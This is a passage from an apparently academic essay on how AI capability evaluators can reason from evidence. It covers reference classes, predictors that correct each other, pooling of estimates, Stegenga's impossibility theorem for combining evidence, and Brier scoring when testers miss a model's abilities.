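Success on harder tasks supports a claim about easier tasks of the same kind, but failure on the harder tasks is little evidence about the easier ones. Inferring from an older model's success that a newer model will also succeed is less reliable, because the UK AI Security Institute found in its tests that new models sometimes fail tasks that their predecessors solved.

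The point also applies outside AI. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* discusses the Fragile Families Challenge, in which researchers tried to predict events in young people's lives. All the predictions were poor, and some researchers wondered whether such events are fundamentally unpredictable. To conclude that, they would first have to rule out other explanations, such as too small a sample or important unmeasured factors.

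### Predictors that correct each other

Roth and Tolbert use disagreements between predictions to find errors, rather than asking which class is relevant. Suppose two methods each give a probability that a model will solve each of 10,000 test items. Both match the observed success rate in every class that anyone has checked. But on 2,000 of the items, the first method always gives a higher probability than the second, averaging 0.70 compared with 0.40.

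The two methods can't both be right about these 2,000 items as a group, and the group is itself a reference class that the evaluator can test. Suppose the model solves 45% of a random sample of 200 of them, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The first method's predictions for the group are then too high by about 0.25 on average. Subtracting 0.25 from each lowers the method's average Brier score by 0.0625 within the group and by 0.0125 over all 10,000 items.

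This always works when two predictors differ by more than ε on at least a fraction ε of the cases.

1. Divide those cases into the ones where the first predictor is higher and the ones where the second is higher. At least one of these groups contains a share of ε/2 or more of all cases.
2. Within that group, the two average predictions differ by more than ε, so the true frequency must be more than ε/2 away from at least one of them.
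3. Measure the frequency and correct whichever predictor is wrong. Its Brier score falls by an amount on the order of ε³.
4. Repeat until the predictors rarely disagree. Because a Brier score can't go below zero, the process must end.

If the predictors start with a Brier score of at most E and we accept a probability δ that the procedure fails, the number of cases needed is on the order of

√E × ln(1/δ) / ε^3.5

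With E = 0.1 and both δ and ε equal to 0.05, the formula gives about 34,000. The two predictors would then agree to within 0.05 on at least 95% of cases. This figure is only a rough guide because the formula leaves out constant factors.

This is the best of the four proposals by the three tests when there is enough data. The evaluator can fix the procedure in advance, it makes analysts agree about most cases, and every correction improves accuracy. But it doesn't guarantee a correct prediction for any particular case.

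It therefore works much better for thousands of test items than for one claim about one model. In the track-record example, an evaluator who relies on class 1 gives the models in both classes a probability of 0.60, while one who relies on class 2 gives them 0.20. The overlap between the classes is their region of disagreement, and it contains at most 26 of the 100 models. To find out who is wrong, they would need the frequency within the overlap, which the record lacks. Testing only the new model wouldn't help much, because a single outcome is compatible with both probabilities.

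The evaluator couldn't get around this by predicting the new model's results on thousands of individual target tasks and adding up the predictions. Correcting those predictions would require the model's actual results on a random sample of the target tasks under the best elicitation. With 400 such results, the evaluator could estimate the model's success rate directly to within about 5 points and wouldn't need the predictors.

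Buchholz is more optimistic about using data to judge individual cases. He argues that deep neural networks can sometimes escape the trade-off between narrow classes and reliable ones. Data with many features per case allow very narrow classes, and data with many cases allow reliable estimates. Large networks that can fit their training data perfectly often predict new cases well, contrary to what statisticians used to expect. This may be because training tends to favor simple solutions that give irrelevant features little weight. Buchholz concludes that such networks can approach Salmon's ideal of using all the relevant features and no others.

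Roth and Tolbert disagree, because equally accurate networks often give different predictions for the same individual. This is a serious objection if a solution has to single out one probability. But Buchholz claims only that networks can find a well-justified answer, not a provably correct one. A bigger obstacle for evaluators is that he assumes a large data set and new cases from the same population as the old ones. A record of 100 models is small, and a model trained by a new method may not belong to the same population.

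### Which other cases to pool

The pooling methods discussed earlier can estimate from the data how much to borrow, but someone still has to decide which cases go into the pool. For example, the statisticians Bradley Efron and Carl Morris took the batting averages of 18 baseball players early in the 1970 season and pulled each one towards the group average. The adjusted figures predicted the rest of the season with less than a third of the total squared error of the unadjusted averages. Efron and Morris pointed out that the theorem behind the method would still hold if one of the quantities were the share of foreign cars in Chicago. The theorem guarantees a lower expected total error, but not a better estimate for any one player, and it doesn't show that cars are relevant to baseball.

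The choice of pool can decide the estimate for a single model. With a spread of 0.5 between models, the earlier model that solved 6 of 10 target tasks has an estimated success rate of 41% when pooled with models that average 30%, and 66% when pooled with models that average 70%.

Efron returned to this problem in his 2010 book *Large-Scale Inference*. One example compares brain scans of dyslexic children with those of other children at about 15,000 points. Analyzing the front and back of the brain separately gives different findings from analyzing them together. Efron suggests giving each case a relevance between 0 and 1 that falls with its distance from the case of interest. Researchers with thousands of points can check whether nearby points behave more alike, but an evaluator with a handful of earlier models usually can't. The evaluator would also have to define the distance between two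 models.

### Can different kinds of evidence be combined at all?

Stegenga (2011), in *An impossibility theorem for amalgamating evidence*, argues that there is a deeper problem. He compares kinds of evidence to voters, each of which ranks several hypotheses by how well it supports them. In his example, the hypotheses are that influenza spreads by contact, by large droplets or through the air, and the evidence includes animal experiments and patterns of infection. He then adapts a famous theorem about voting by the economist Kenneth Arrow. If there are at least two kinds of evidence and three hypotheses, no rule for combining the rankings can meet all of these conditions:

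- If every kind of evidence ranks one hypothesis above another, so does the combined ranking.
- No single kind of evidence always determines the result.
- The combined order of two hypotheses depends only on how each kind of evidence ranks those two.
- The rule produces a consistent ranking whatever the individual rankings are.

Combining different kinds of evidence by majority vote can produce a circular ranking. Suppose an evaluator considers whether a model has full, partial or no capability. One kind of evidence favors full over partial over none, a second favors partial over none over full, and a third favors none over full over partial. Two of the three then favor full over partial, two favor partial over none, and two favor none over full.

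The theorem doesn't apply to a plain capability claim, which is either true or false and so gives only two hypotheses. It does apply to three levels of capability, but the circle depends on the third ranking, which puts both extremes above the middle. Evidence about how much ability a model has will rarely support such a ranking. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting among an odd number of voters can't produce a circle if every voter has a favorite and likes options less the further they are from it.

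Stegenga also assumes that we have only rankings, and he accepts that his theorem wouldn't hold for a method that uses numerical degrees of support. Lehtinen (2013), in *On the Impossibility of Amalgamating Evidence*, objects that we often have numbers and shouldn't discard them. He gives an example in which the rankings form a circle, but adding numerical scores puts one hypothesis clearly ahead. If we learn that one source is far more reliable than the others, we can give it more weight, and a different hypothesis comes out ahead. Statisticians routinely use such weighting, and Gelman and O'Rourke (2024), in *Statistics as a social activity*, describe how multilevel models combine data with wider information by weighted averaging.

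Stegenga replies that in much of science the numbers are too vague to use. This is sometimes true of AI evaluation, for example when the evidence is an expert's impression of some transcripts. But most of the evidence is scores, and evaluators can estimate how strongly a score supports a claim.

Lehtinen's more relevant argument is that we can't choose which evidence to combine without first judging that some evidence deserves a weight above zero and the rest doesn't. So we always know something about relevance before we start. He accepts, though, that no mechanical procedure gives the exact weights. The theorem therefore poses little problem for evaluators, but rejecting it doesn't settle how much each result should count.

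### Scoring a probability when the outcome can change

The third test requires comparing predictions with outcomes. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but the recorded outcome for a capability claim may be wrong, usually because testers missed an ability. For example, better elicitation raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-Bench Verified from below half to above half. Suppose an evaluator had given a probability of 0.8 to the claim that the model could solve at least half the tasks. The prediction's Brier score would be 0.64 using the lower result and 0.04 using the higher one.

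The claim applies to a particular date, so methods invented later don't affect it. But if the testers overlooked a method that already existed, the recorded outcome was wrong from the start.

Such errors bias the scores in favor of evaluators who give low probabilities. Suppose 60% of a group of models have a capability, but testers miss it in a quarter of the capable ones, so only 45% are recorded as having it. An evaluator who gives every model the correct probability of 0.60 will have an expected Brier score of 0.27. One who says 0.45 will score about 0.25 and look more accurate.

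If we know the share m of capable models that testers miss, and they never wrongly record an incapable model as capable, we can correct the scores. For a stated probability p, a recorded failure scores p² as usual, and a recorded success scores

((1 − p)² − m × p²) / (1 − m)

The expected value of the average then equals the Brier score we would get from perfect records. In the example, the evaluator who says 0.60 now scores 0.24 and the one who says 0.45 scores 0.26, which puts them in the right order.

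To estimate m, evaluators have to retest a random sample of the models recorded as failing, using more thorough tests but only methods known at the stated date. In the example, about 27% of these models would turn out to be capable, and a sample of 20 would measure that share with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The sample has to be random because evaluators who retest only the models they already suspect are capable will overestimate how often testers miss something.

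Another option is to predict something easier to observe, such as whether a named team with a fixed budget will get the model to solve at least half of the tasks by a certain date. Everyone can agree on whether that happened. But this claim is narrower, and a company that needs to know what a determined attacker could achieve would still have to judge how far the team fell short of the best elicitation.

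Even with perfect outcome data, scoring evaluators' probabilities takes a long record. If the true frequency is 0.60, an evaluator who says 0.60 and one who says 0.45 differ by only 0.0225 in expected Brier score. It would take about 160 independent models for that gap to exceed the usual 95% margin of error. Predictions about individual test items accumulate much faster, so evaluators can use them to check how well they judge differences between tasks or agent programs. Those checks won't reveal an ability that every set-up in the data failed to bring out.
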